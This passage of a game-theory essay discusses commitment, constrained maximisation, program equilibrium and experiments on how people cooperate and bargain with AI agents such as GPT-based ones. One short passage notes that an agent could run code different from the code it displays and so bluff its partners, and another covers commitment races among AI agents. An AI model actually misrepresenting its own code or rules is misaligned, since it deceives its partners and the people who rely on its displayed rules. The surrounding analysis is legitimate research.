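If k is ½, the stable weight is one third. Two joint-payoff maximisers would earn 882 points each, but a self-interested newcomer would earn 900 against either of them, so they couldn't keep newcomers out. If k is −½, the stable weight is −0.2, so players will accept a slightly lower payoff to reduce the other's. Bolle and Possajennikov, who extended the model in 2000, showed that such spite can be stable when players' actions harm each other.

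In this game, k determines both whether a player's effort helps the other and whether their efforts reinforce each other. In other games, effort can help the other player without reinforcing that player's effort. Suppose two people work on a shared project that gives each of them 12G − G²/2 points, where G is their total effort, and each loses points equal to half the square of their own effort. If both are self-interested, each contributes 4 units and gets 56 points. If one is a joint-payoff maximiser, it contributes 6 units and the other cuts back to 3. The joint-payoff maximiser gets 49.5 points and the other gets 63. Each benefits from the other's work throughout, but concern for the other still lowers the maximiser's own payoff because one person's effort replaces some of the other's.

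In these games, an agent's concern for its partner can benefit the agent only if the partner knows about it. A partner who couldn't detect the concern would not respond to it, so the agent would give up some of its own payoff to help and get nothing back. As for the total payoff, *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) finds that a group of altruists can end up with less than a group of selfish players, but only in unstable equilibria, which small disturbances would upset.

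### Which features decide the outcome

A partner's foresight helps the agent when the agent moves last, divides everything that the partner's move affects, and gives the partner more when the total is larger. In the running example, B moves last but can't divide the proceeds. Suppose instead that B received the proceeds and A knew that B would split them equally. With the original deal, A would get 65 points by pressing and 70 by sharing, so it would share. With the (150, 10) deal, pressing would give each of them 80, so A would press. The total would be the 160 that utilitarians want, and B would receive the compensation that contractarians think it is owed.

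Moving last does not by itself give a player an advantage. A responder in the ultimatum game moves last but can only accept the proposer's division or destroy the whole sum. In the trust game, the partner moves last and controls the division, so the agent has no protection. If the agent moves last but controls only part of the outcome, as in the saving example, it does better to fix its contribution in advance, provided that the partner's later choice affects only the partner.

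When nobody can redistribute the payoffs, caring about the partner's payoff lowers the agent's own payoff if the players' actions offset each other, but can raise it if the actions reinforce each other and the partner knows that the agent cares. Even then, maximising the joint payoff may give the partner's payoff more weight than is best for the agent. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the agent is safe from exploitation only if the partner's move changes which reply gives the larger total payoff, as it does with a punishment payoff of 60 but not with one of 30.

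## Recognising the partner and carrying out a refusal

Utilitarians and contractarians can both recommend a policy of refusing lopsided deals, but B must then be ready to refuse at a loss if A pushes for one anyway. A utilitarian B that refuses the original (120, 10) deal lowers the joint payoff from 130 points to 60. A contractarian B that refuses the (120, 35) deal gives up 5 points of its own.

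A policy of refusing is worth having only if A is likely enough to learn of it before moving. Suppose A learns B's policy with probability t, and otherwise expects B to accept and so presses. With the original deal, a utilitarian B expects a total of 140t + 60(1 − t) from the policy, which is more than the 130 from accepting only if t is above 7/8. With the (120, 35) deal, a contractarian B expects 70t + 30(1 − t) points for itself, which is more than the 35 from accepting if t is above 1/8, so the policy can be worthwhile even when A usually doesn't know about it.

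### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier argued that it can be rational to become someone who keeps costly agreements. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever maximises its own payoff, given what others will do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners who are disposed to cooperate too, as long as the result is nearly fair and leaves little more to be gained. It behaves like a straightforward maximiser with anyone else. Unlike a joint-payoff maximiser, it doesn't knowingly cooperate with a defector.

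In a prisoner's dilemma, straightforward maximisers do better than constrained maximisers if dispositions are hidden, because they sometimes get the temptation payoff from a constrained maximiser. They do worse if dispositions are fully visible, because constrained maximisers then cooperate only with one another.

In Gauthier's main case, people can judge one another better than by guessing but sometimes get it wrong. Esmaeili sets out the calculation, scaling the payoffs so that the temptation is 1 and the sucker's payoff is 0. The payoff is c from mutual cooperation and d from mutual defection. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the probability is q that it fails to recognise its partner but the partner recognises and exploits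 it.

Both types get d unless something else happens. For a constrained maximiser, successful cooperation adds c − d and exploitation takes away d, so it expects

d + rp(c − d) − (1 − r)qd.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − d whenever it exploits someone, so it expects

d + rq(1 − d).

The constrained maximiser does better exactly when

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d / [r(c − d)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a partner with the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from being exploited, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. If c is 2/3, d is 1/3 and half the population is constrained, the terms are 2 and 1, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as being deceived. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90 per cent of the time, straightforward maximisers must fool them less than 30 per cent of the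 time.

With these payoffs the threshold equals 1 + 1/r. It rises to 11 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and it stays above 2 even if nearly everyone is. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With half the population constrained, it is 2.5 for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0. Raising the punishment payoff from 30 to 60 lifts it to 10, because cooperation then adds only 10 points to what the players would get anyway. Gauthier responds to thresholds like these by saying that people should work on their ability to tell who is sincere.

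### When the second player sees the first move

Gauthier's calculation assumes that the players choose simultaneously. A player who moves second already knows whether its partner cooperated, and can avoid the sucker's payoff by answering defection with defection. Only the first player has to judge the other's disposition.

Let p now be the probability that the first player recognises someone who will reciprocate, and q the probability that the first player mistakes a defector for such a person. The first player cooperates only if it expects reciprocation. A second player who reciprocates expects d + p(c − d), and one who defects expects d + q(1 − d), so reciprocating pays when

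p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d).

With Gauthier's payoffs, the threshold is 2 and no longer depends on how many people are constrained. However, as with Sugden's condition of assurance, this works with strategic partners only if the second player reciprocates regardless of the first player's motive. Gauthier's definition allows a constrained maximiser to defect against anyone it believes to be a straightforward maximiser.

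Seeing the partner cooperate also tempts the second player to defect, which yields 1 instead of 2/3. The second player no longer needs its reputation for reciprocating to get that cooperation. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why a rational person wouldn't drop the disposition to reciprocate at that point.

Gauthier could say that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. MacIntosh replies that, by the same standard, it is now rational to acquire the disposition to defect. Making the cooperative disposition permanent would solve the practical problem, and people might have good reason to want this, since a disposition they could drop would not reassure their partners. But MacIntosh thinks they would then have rationally arranged to behave irrationally later.

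MacIntosh sees two ways to understand Gauthier's disposition to cooperate, and thinks Gauthier has to give something up on either reading. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes people cooperate regardless of what they want at the time. Their cooperation then isn't voluntary. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. Cooperation is then voluntary, but nothing constrains these people, because they are doing what they most want to do. MacIntosh favours the second reading.

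The dilemma matters less to someone designing an agent than to someone deciding how to live. A designer who wants B to refuse lopsided deals can build in a mechanism or a preference, and needs only to be sure that B will follow it. The dilemma returns if B can reconsider its rules during a game.

### Resolute choice

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that constrained maximisers benefit from the opportunities they get, not from the choices they then make. Partners offer them deals that a straightforward maximiser wouldn't get. McClennen's own theory explains how a rational person could accept such a deal and still keep to it.

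*Resolute Choice in interaction* (Lotito, 2007) describes the theory by comparing three ways of planning. A myopic person adopts the plan that looks best now and abandons it when something else looks better. A sophisticated person foresees that they would do this and considers only plans they will want to complete. A resolute person adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if they would otherwise have preferred to do something else when the time came. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma with a punishment payoff of 30, a sophisticated second player knows they will defect, so a partner who understands this defects too and both get 30. If the second player is resolute and the partner knows it, both cooperate and get 70.

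Backward induction seems to rule out keeping a resolution to cooperate. Once the partner has cooperated, the second player gets 100 by defecting, so the partner should ignore any such resolution the second player made earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise asks why anybody should expect a player to carry out an intention when the player would benefit from ignoring it.

McClennen answers by rejecting separability, the assumption that a rational person treats what remains of a decision as a new problem. As Lotito explains, McClennen thinks a principle of choice is rational only if it helps people achieve their aims, and people who obey separability do worse by their own standards. He also denies that resolute people act against their preferences. A person's preferences can depend on the plan they are following, so he considers "constrained maximiser" a misleading name for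 resolute people.

McClennen treats a person at different times as a series of selves with different interests. He expects a resolute plan to work when both the earlier and the later self do better than they would under sophisticated choice, though he doesn't claim that people can stick to every plan. Reciprocating in the prisoner's dilemma meets the condition because both selves get 70 points instead of 30.

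A refusal is harder to justify in this way. Suppose A has pressed for the (120, 35) deal despite B's plan to refuse it. Sticking to the plan gives B 30 points, while a sophisticated B would have had 35, so neither the self that made the plan nor the self that carries it out gains from being resolute. McClennen's condition therefore gives more support to keeping a promise that has worked than to carrying out a threat that has failed. B would never have to carry out the threat if A believed it, but A has to judge whether B would actually refuse.

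Lotito tested how people plan in three games where one player could move first and third and the other moved second. Subjects discussed their decisions in groups before choosing complete strategies. Many aimed for outcomes that were better for both players than the result of backward induction, and the recorded discussions suggest that they chose them mainly for that reason. When there were two such outcomes, Nash's bargaining rule did little to explain which one they aimed for. The discussions may have encouraged cooperation, so the results are weaker evidence about players who have to plan alone.

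### Tacit commitments

Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, extend virtual bargaining to games with several moves. They argue that even self-interested players can commit themselves without saying anything, by working out what they would have agreed before the game started.

The main example is a motorist at a remote petrol station. Filling the tank costs the attendant 4 points and is worth 8 to the motorist, and the price is 6. A completed sale therefore gives each of them 2 points. If the motorist doesn't pay, the attendant can start a fight in which each of them loses 10 points.

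| What happens | Motorist's payoff | Attendant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No petrol | 0 | 0 |
| Petrol and payment | 2 | 2 |
| Petrol, no payment, no fight | 8 | −4 |
| Petrol, no payment, fight | −2 | −14 |

By backward induction, the attendant won't fight, so the motorist won't pay and the attendant won't provide any petrol. Each virtual bargainer instead judges a possible agreement by the worse of two cases, one in which the partner keeps to it and one in which the partner does whatever is best for itself. Suppose they have tacitly agreed that the attendant will fight if the motorist doesn't pay. The motorist then pays, because he or she gets 2 points by paying and could end up with −2 by not paying.

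A motorist can have reason to pay even if the attendant might not fight. If the probability of a fight is x, a motorist who doesn't pay expects 8 − 10x points, which is no better than paying when x is at least 0.6. Similarly, in the running example, if B refuses with probability x, A expects 120 − 90x points from pressing, so any probability above 5/9 is enough to make A share.

The model can also support promises. In a version of the Centipede game, two piles of money start at $1 and $4. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the other pile to the partner, or passes, which doubles both piles. With six moves, the first player takes $4 immediately under backward induction. Virtual bargainers always pass, so the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64. The second player could have taken $128 at the last move, but the first would still have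 received $32.

These results depend on the players settling the whole agreement beforehand. If they reconsider it at each move, the attendant decides not to fight once the motorist has refused to pay, and the model makes the same predictions as backward induction. Melkonyan and colleagues conclude that people benefit from keeping to such agreements only if others know they will keep to them. They suggest that emotions such as anger help, because an angry person is less likely to reconsider.

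MacIntosh's question still applies to the attendant, who loses 10 points by fighting when the threat has already failed. The model shows how players would benefit from not reconsidering, but it doesn't give a self-interested person a reason not to reconsider at that moment.

The dynamic model also does not settle what B should do about the (120, 35) deal. It measures gains from the worst payoff that a player gets in any workable agreement, which is 70 for A and 35 for B. These are also the players' maximin payoffs, so the model does not determine whether sharing or the deal is better, and neither did Karpus and Radzvilas's measure from that reference point. The attendant's threat makes possible a sale that benefits both players, whereas B's threat in this version only moves the outcome towards B and lowers the total.

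### What people do with a binding commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that bargainers can gain by limiting their own freedom to give way. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this with 288 students in Germany, who played ultimatum games over 12 euros. If a deal failed, the proposer still got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds in the same role, with a different partner each time.

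The game had three versions, with 96 students in each. In the ordinary version, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see. In the second, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, and the responder couldn't lower it. In the third, both players made binding commitments at the same time and then learned each other's choices.

Responders who could commit demanded an average of about 6.4 euros, by the researchers' estimate, and their most common choice was an equal split of 6. If everyone were self-interested, they would have demanded 10 euros and left proposers with the 2 they would get anyway, but none did. By the end, commitments in the version where only responders could commit were still about 2.7 euros higher than the hidden minimums in the ordinary game.

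Visible commitments also helped the players reach agreement. In the late rounds, deals succeeded about 21 percentage points more often than in the ordinary game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more often when both could. Responders earned over 2 euros more than in the ordinary game, while proposers' earnings stayed about the same, so most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. When only responders could commit, they earned about as much as proposers, so proposers no longer had an advantage.

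Chlaß and Miettinen think this restraint reflects reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. A responder who demands half leaves the proposer something worth having, so the proposer is more willing to agree. The experiment supports the view that a partner who learns of a refusal in advance will adapt to it. Because the computer enforced every commitment, the experiment doesn't show whether people can carry out such refusals unaided.

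### Programs that read each other's code

A program can do what the computer did in that experiment by following a rule its designer fixed beforehand. If partners can read the rule, they don't have to infer it from the agent's manner or reputation.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each program sees the other's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 under the name program equilibrium, and the idea goes back to work from the 1980s. The simplest successful program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both people submit it, both programs cooperate, and if one person switches to a different program, the other person's program defects. Cooperation is then stable even though the game is played once and both people are self-interested.

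A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because two such programs that differ only in an irrelevant detail will defect against each other. Running the other program to see what it does is more flexible, but if each program runs the other first, neither ever finishes. One solution is for a program to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Another is to cooperate outright with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs eventually stop simulating each other, and both cooperate.

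Peter Danielson's programs can be more selective. One approximates constrained maximisation and cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Another cooperates only with a partner that would cooperate in return but would defect if the program defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this second program does as well as the first against both of them and against programs that always defect, and does better against unconditional cooperators because it exploits them. A joint-payoff maximiser that cooperates whatever its partner does can therefore be exploited even by partners that cooperate with each other.

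In the running example, B sees A's move and needs A's code only to decide how to respond. Suppose B's program refuses after Press unless A's program is on a list of cooperative programs. If A's program is listed, B's program picks the reply with the larger joint payoff. A program is cooperative if it chooses whichever move leads to the largest joint payoff. B's program compares A's code with the list without running it, so if A runs B's program, it will finish and return an answer. The table gives B's payoff, then the joint payoff.

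| A's program | (120, 10) deal | (150, 10) deal |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, reads B's code | 70 of 140 | 70 of 140 |
| Cooperative | 70 of 140 | 10 of 160 |
| Always presses | 30 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

A strategic program shares because it predicts that B would refuse if it pressed. Under the original deal, a cooperative program also shares, because sharing gives the pair 140 points and pressing gives 130. Under the (150, 10) deal, it presses and B accepts, which gives the pair 20 points more than sharing. The exception for cooperative programs also helps if one presses by mistake under the original deal, because B accepts and the pair gets 130 points instead of 60.

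However, B can check how A's program chooses but not why someone submitted it. A selfish designer who knows their program will play as A should submit a cooperative one for the (150, 10) deal, because it earns 150 points while a strategic program would earn 70. Anyone who receives only B's points would prefer B to refuse that deal from every partner.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that program equilibrium explains which program a rational designer would submit, but not how an agent should reason for itself. Program equilibrium avoids MacIntosh's difficulty because the designer chooses before the game and the program doesn't reconsider. But an agent that learns or rewrites its own rules would still need a reason to keep to the designer's plan.

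### Playing against a copy

Software is easy to copy, and different people may use the same agent to act for them. An agent in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma against its own copy can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. Let m be the probability that their choices match. With payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0, the agent expects 70m points if it cooperates and 30m + 100(1 − m) if it defects, so cooperating looks better if m is above 5/7.

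Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends it, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Conitzer and Oesterheld say this debate gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that cooperates with its copies. They cite work suggesting that one common learning method behaves more as causal decision theory recommends.

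The argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself is weaker in a sequential game. A copy that moves second already knows whether the first one cooperated, so its choice is no longer evidence about that move. The first copy can predict the second by asking what it would do in that position. If it would defect after the other player cooperated, it should defect on the first move, and both copies get 30. Two copies of a program that reciprocates cooperation get 70 each.

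When two copies of a joint-payoff maximiser play the running example with the original deal, the copy playing A shares, so no problem arises. With the (150, 10) deal, A presses and B accepts. This suits users whose agents are equally likely to play either role, but not a user whose agent always plays B.

### Unreliable code and commitment races

Reading the code helps only if the partner can work out what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect that agents built for different purposes may have very different code, which would make simple comparisons of their code useless. A partner who can't tell whether B would refuse may press B to find out.

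An agent may also run different code from the code it displays. B doesn't need to prove beyond doubt that its displayed refusal is real, because A will share if it thinks there is more than a 5/9 chance that it is. But up to four in nine of the agents displaying such a rule could then be bluffing and still get 70 points. Like Gauthier's straightforward maximisers, the bluffers benefit from the honesty of others, and if there were more of them, partners would press against everybody.

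A can make commitments too. If A irrevocably commits to pressing and B finds out, no policy of B's can change A's move. With the (120, 35) deal, both a self-interested B and a joint-payoff maximiser would then accept. Each player therefore wants to commit before the other does. Each may even want to avoid learning about the other's commitment, since knowing about it may tempt them to give way. If A commits to pressing and B commits to refusing, they get 30 points each. People who study advanced AI agents call this rush to commit first a commitment race, and worry that it rewards agents for binding themselves before they have thought through the consequences.

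Resolving never to give in helps B only with partners who are still choosing their move according to what B will do. It has no effect on those who have already committed themselves, perhaps for the same reason as B, and they are as bad for B as partners who never learn its policy. With the original deal, a utilitarian B should therefore plan to refuse only if fewer than one partner in eight will press whatever its policy.

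Commitments didn't have this effect in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment when both players could commit at the same time. After some practice, nearly all players committed to 5 or 6 euros, and almost no deals failed. They had an obvious equal split to settle on and several rounds in which to find it, which agents that meet once in a lopsided game don't have.

A slower process might be safer, in which players take turns giving up some of their options and check each step before taking the next. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to disarmament. Programs could do it by adding lines of code that rule out certain choices. The process doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general. It also works only if both players gain from the result. With the (120, 35) deal, A has no reason to give up Press, because it would then get 70 points instead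 of 120.

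## How people treat cooperative machines, and which solution they follow

People often give up points that a strategic partner would take. In the trust game, the second player gets 100 points by keeping everything and 70 by repaying the first player's trust. Karpus and colleagues found that 75 per cent of second players repaid a human who had trusted them, but only 34 per cent repaid a machine.

At these rates, a first player who trusts can expect about 53 points if it is human and about 24 if it is a machine. Stopping gives 30, so a self-interested machine would stop. A joint-payoff maximiser would trust anyway, because trusting raises the expected total from 60 points to about 114. It would expect about 6 points less for itself than if it stopped, compared with 30 less against a strategic partner.

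### Exploitation or distrust?

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they expect machines to cooperate and they feel freer to take advantage of them. Karpus and colleagues had about 1,000 people play the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma or one of two other simultaneous games. To separate the two explanations, they also asked participants to predict what their partner would do.

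In Chicken, two players who cooperate get 70 points each. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 20. If both defect, they get nothing. In Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with a machine | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate |
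|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, moving first | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, moving second | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from machines as from humans, and none of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. Distrust couldn't explain the second players' choices in the trust game anyway, because they had already seen the machine cooperate. For the other two games where a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator, the researchers looked separately at people who expected their partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 per cent of them cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with a machine. In Chicken, the figures were 73 and 57 per cent.

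The researchers used Stag Hunt to test whether people simply want to beat machines. In this game, someone who defects against a cooperator scores 50 points to the cooperator's zero, but earns 50 fewer than by cooperating. People cooperated with machines nearly as often as with humans, and the small difference could be due to chance. They also trusted machines as readily as they trusted humans when moving first in the trust game, a role in which they had nothing to gain by exploiting their partner.

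People also did not treat machines as they treat humans from other groups. Earlier research with the same games found that people cooperate less with such outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them.

A first player who trusts may only be hoping for 70 points, so the second player may not see the move as kind. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game of Reciprocity, in which the first player can pass the decision to the second and the second can pass it back. The first player then chooses between two stars each and four stars for themselves, with each star worth 50 cents. A second player who passes the decision back risks getting nothing and can't get more than by stopping. In human pairs, 55 per cent of second players took that risk.

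Of the first players who reached the last choice, 43 per cent of those paired with a human shared, compared with 22 per cent of those paired with a machine. Each group had only about 50 people, but the pattern matches that in the trust game. Those who kept everything also felt less guilty if their partner was a machine.

### Machines that imitated people

The machines in these experiments imitated choices that people had made in the same games, rather than maximising the joint payoff. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human. Only about half the participants in the prisoner's dilemma expected the machine to cooperate.

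A partner who knew that the machine maximised the joint payoff would have no such doubt. With the payoffs used here, the machine cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken whatever its partner does. In Stag Hunt, it cooperates if it assigns a probability above one quarter to its partner cooperating.

It isn't obvious how people would respond to this certainty. A strategic partner would know that defecting is safe, but in nearly all these games people were more likely to cooperate if they expected cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, 54 per cent of those who expected a machine to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 36 per cent of all participants who faced one. But cooperative people may also be more inclined to expect cooperation, so changing people's expectations might have less effect than this difference implies.

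The results also depend on where people live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the original study. The Japanese participants cooperated with machines as much as with humans and felt much the same about exploiting either, whereas the Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans.

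The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, though possibly less than Americans did. They discuss surveys in which more people in Japan than in the United States think that robots can have emotions, and research suggesting that people in Japan view robots less favourably. The experiment shows that exploiting cooperative machines isn't universal among people, but it did not test why the two countries differ.

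### Who receives the machine's points?

A machine has no use for money. If nobody receives its points, a person who repays its trust gives up 30 points and benefits no one, so even a utilitarian who counts only what people receive should keep the 100 points.

In follow-up experiments with 636 people, Karpus and colleagues told half of them that an institution would receive the money the machine earned. People still exploited the machine in the trust game. They cooperated more in Chicken than before. The researchers attribute this increase partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution and willingness to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

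von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed 160 earlier studies and found that 132 hadn't told participants what happened to the machine's payoff. They then ran an experiment in which 899 people chose repeatedly between an option that was better for themselves and one that was more generous to their partner. In some games the partner was passive, and in others the partner had moved first.

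| Partner and recipient of its payoff | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A human, who keeps it | 29.9% |
| A machine, with another participant receiving it | 24.3% |
| A machine, with its programmer receiving it | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about the recipient | 14.5% |
| A machine, which keeps it | 13.4% |
| A machine, with nobody receiving it | 9.4% |

People were much more generous to a machine if its earnings went to a human, but still less generous than when they dealt with that human directly. Participants who were ahead of a human partner gave the partner's payoff an estimated weight of 0.35 and their own 0.65. This means they would give up to about 53 pence of their own money for the partner to gain another pound, whereas a joint-payoff maximiser would give up to a whole pound. The weight on the partner's payoff fell to about 0.25 for a machine with a human beneficiary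 and to roughly zero for a machine without one.

These weights help explain the trust game. If the second player gives the first player's payoff a weight of w, keeping everything is worth 100(1 − w) and repaying is worth 70, so the second player repays if w is above 0.3. The average weight is just above this threshold for a human partner and just below it for a machine with a human beneficiary. People may repay more often than these weights imply if they also want to return a kindness.

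People who want to keep the money and don't know who receives the machine's payoff may choose to believe that nobody does, because then keeping it harms no one. Among participants who had no information, 42 per cent thought that nobody received the payoff, compared with 18 per cent of a separate group who read the same instructions but didn't play.

Other experiments suggest that giving a machine's payoff to a human doesn't fully solve the problem, and that people do distrust some machines. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for real people, who received the payoffs. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants and covered five games. In the trust game, 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT and 74 per cent trusted a human. People also cooperated less with ChatGPT than with humans, at 49 per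 cent against 56 in the prisoner's dilemma and 70 against 76 in Stag Hunt.

People can't gain by defecting against a cooperator in Stag Hunt, so exploitation doesn't explain that drop. Participants also rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. The results may differ from the earlier ones because Karpus and colleagues described their machine as reasoning like a human. Another possible reason is that Dvorak and colleagues asked many participants to make one decision with a human partner and another with ChatGPT, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

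The drop persisted when people could personalise ChatGPT's decisions by answering seven questions about themselves. But participants behaved normally when they couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, even though they expected others to delegate and people delegated about 41 per cent of decisions in that condition. Hiding whether ChatGPT made the decision might therefore protect the person it represents, but only by withholding information that the partner would apparently act on.

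### Fairness works better than unconditional cooperation

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested an agent much closer to a joint-payoff maximiser. In China, 1,152 students played a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma against either other people or agents based on the language model GPT-4. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and the players exchanged messages before choosing.

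The researchers gave the agents one of three personas. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own payoffs, and cooperative agents tried to maximise the joint outcome. Fair agents tried to avoid unequal outcomes but gave slightly more weight to their own interests. The researchers didn't tell any of them whether to cooperate or keep promises. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, the fair agents usually did, and the selfish agents usually defected.

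When participants knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as people cooperated with one another. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with selfish ones. The overall pattern was the same when participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or a machine.

People rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than humans, so dislike doesn't explain why they defected. They often agreed to cooperate with these agents, but broke those agreements more often than agreements with fair agents. Participants who had played with cooperative agents were divided on what others in their position would do. Some expected people to return the agents' cooperation, and others expected people to exploit it.

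Fair agents sometimes broke agreements too, mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest that this resembles people's willingness to cooperate as long as others do. Participants met the same type of agent in every round, so they could learn whether defecting against it was safe. The experiment doesn't establish that the fair agents' occasional defections made people cooperate more, because the personas also differed in how they wrote and reasoned.

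The fair agents must have earned more on average than the cooperative ones. People cooperated with them more, and against the same choices in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sometimes defects earns more than one that always cooperates. The effect on the joint payoff is less clear, because a fair agent's defection reduces its partner's payoff. A person who receives only the agent's points would prefer the fair agent, while a utilitarian would want to know how much its partners lose when it defects.

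Most language models don't come with one of these personas. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an earlier study by Bauer and colleagues in which GPT played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous human. GPT often cooperated, and its behaviour fitted a conditional concern for both players' welfare better than narrow self-interest.

People may also find it harder to exploit a cooperative machine in a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which three people and a computer player chose how much to contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. The computer always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the previous average, and the researchers labelled it either human or AI. Participants saw only anonymous results for the group. The group's contributions predicted how much people cooperated,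 but the label did not. The game was repeated, so people had reasons to cooperate that they don't have in a one-shot game.

### Bargaining with a machine

Most of the experiments so far gave people a choice between cooperating and defecting. In bargaining, people can also press for better terms without giving up on an agreement.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 people in Osaka to divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, which the second player can accept or reject. After rejecting it, the second player makes a counteroffer, which the first player can reject to make a final offer. Each rejection multiplies the first player's eventual payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

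Backward induction gives the first player a large advantage. In the final stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, which by then would be worth 36 to the first player. The second player must therefore offer 60 points in the middle stage, since 60 × 0.6 is 36, and can keep only 40, worth 16 to the second player. A self-interested first player therefore offers 16 points at the start, and a self-interested second player accepts.

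Almost nobody offered as little as a strategic partner would. People offered other humans an average of 41.7 points and GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to humans and 9 of 130 to GPT-5.4. They were therefore more willing to seek a larger share from a machine, but still behaved very differently from a strategic partner.

GPT-5.4 didn't maximise the joint payoff here either. Any immediate agreement gives the players 100 points in total, and delay shrinks the total, so a joint-payoff maximiser would accept every opening offer. GPT-5.4 rejected about 16 per cent of them. When it made the opening offer, it almost always offered 40 points.

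People accepted about 86 per cent of GPT-5.4's opening offers below 50 points, and 85 per cent of such offers from humans. In all 18 cases where people rejected the machine's opening offer, their counteroffer would have given them less than they had turned down, compared with 11 of 15 rejections of human offers. Almost any rejection of GPT-5.4's usual offer has this result, because someone who rejects 40 points can get at most 40 in the next stage, and only by demanding everything. The difference therefore needn't mean that people were more eager to punish the machine.

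In another version, the machine's earnings could affect a different participant's payment. Acceptance of its offers below 50 points rose to 98 per cent, but people's offers to it hardly changed. Perhaps responders didn't want to punish another person for the machine's offer. But the researchers had told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so some may have accepted because they hoped to benefit from the machine's points themselves. With 26 participants in each version, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how large these effects are.

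A larger experiment isolated the effect of the AI label. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it. All 2,234 participants were human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. Players didn't know how they appeared to the others.

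In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human. The other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind made opening offers of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players labelled as AI made a smaller distinction, offering 3.2 and 2.6.

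Describing the AI as acting for a human made little difference. The gap was about 15 pence a round with that description and 16 pence when the AI was described as independent. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest effect, but this result is less encouraging than von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people are much more generous when a human benefits.

Players labelled as AI also earned less when all three players accepted the agreement. A player may accept poor terms because the other two could make a deal without them, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the terms are fair.

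### Larger totals or acceptable terms?

Most of the games researchers use to study cooperation don't reveal whether people are utilitarians or contractarians. In the trust game, repaying trust gives both players 70 points, which is both the largest total and an equal split. The same is true of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

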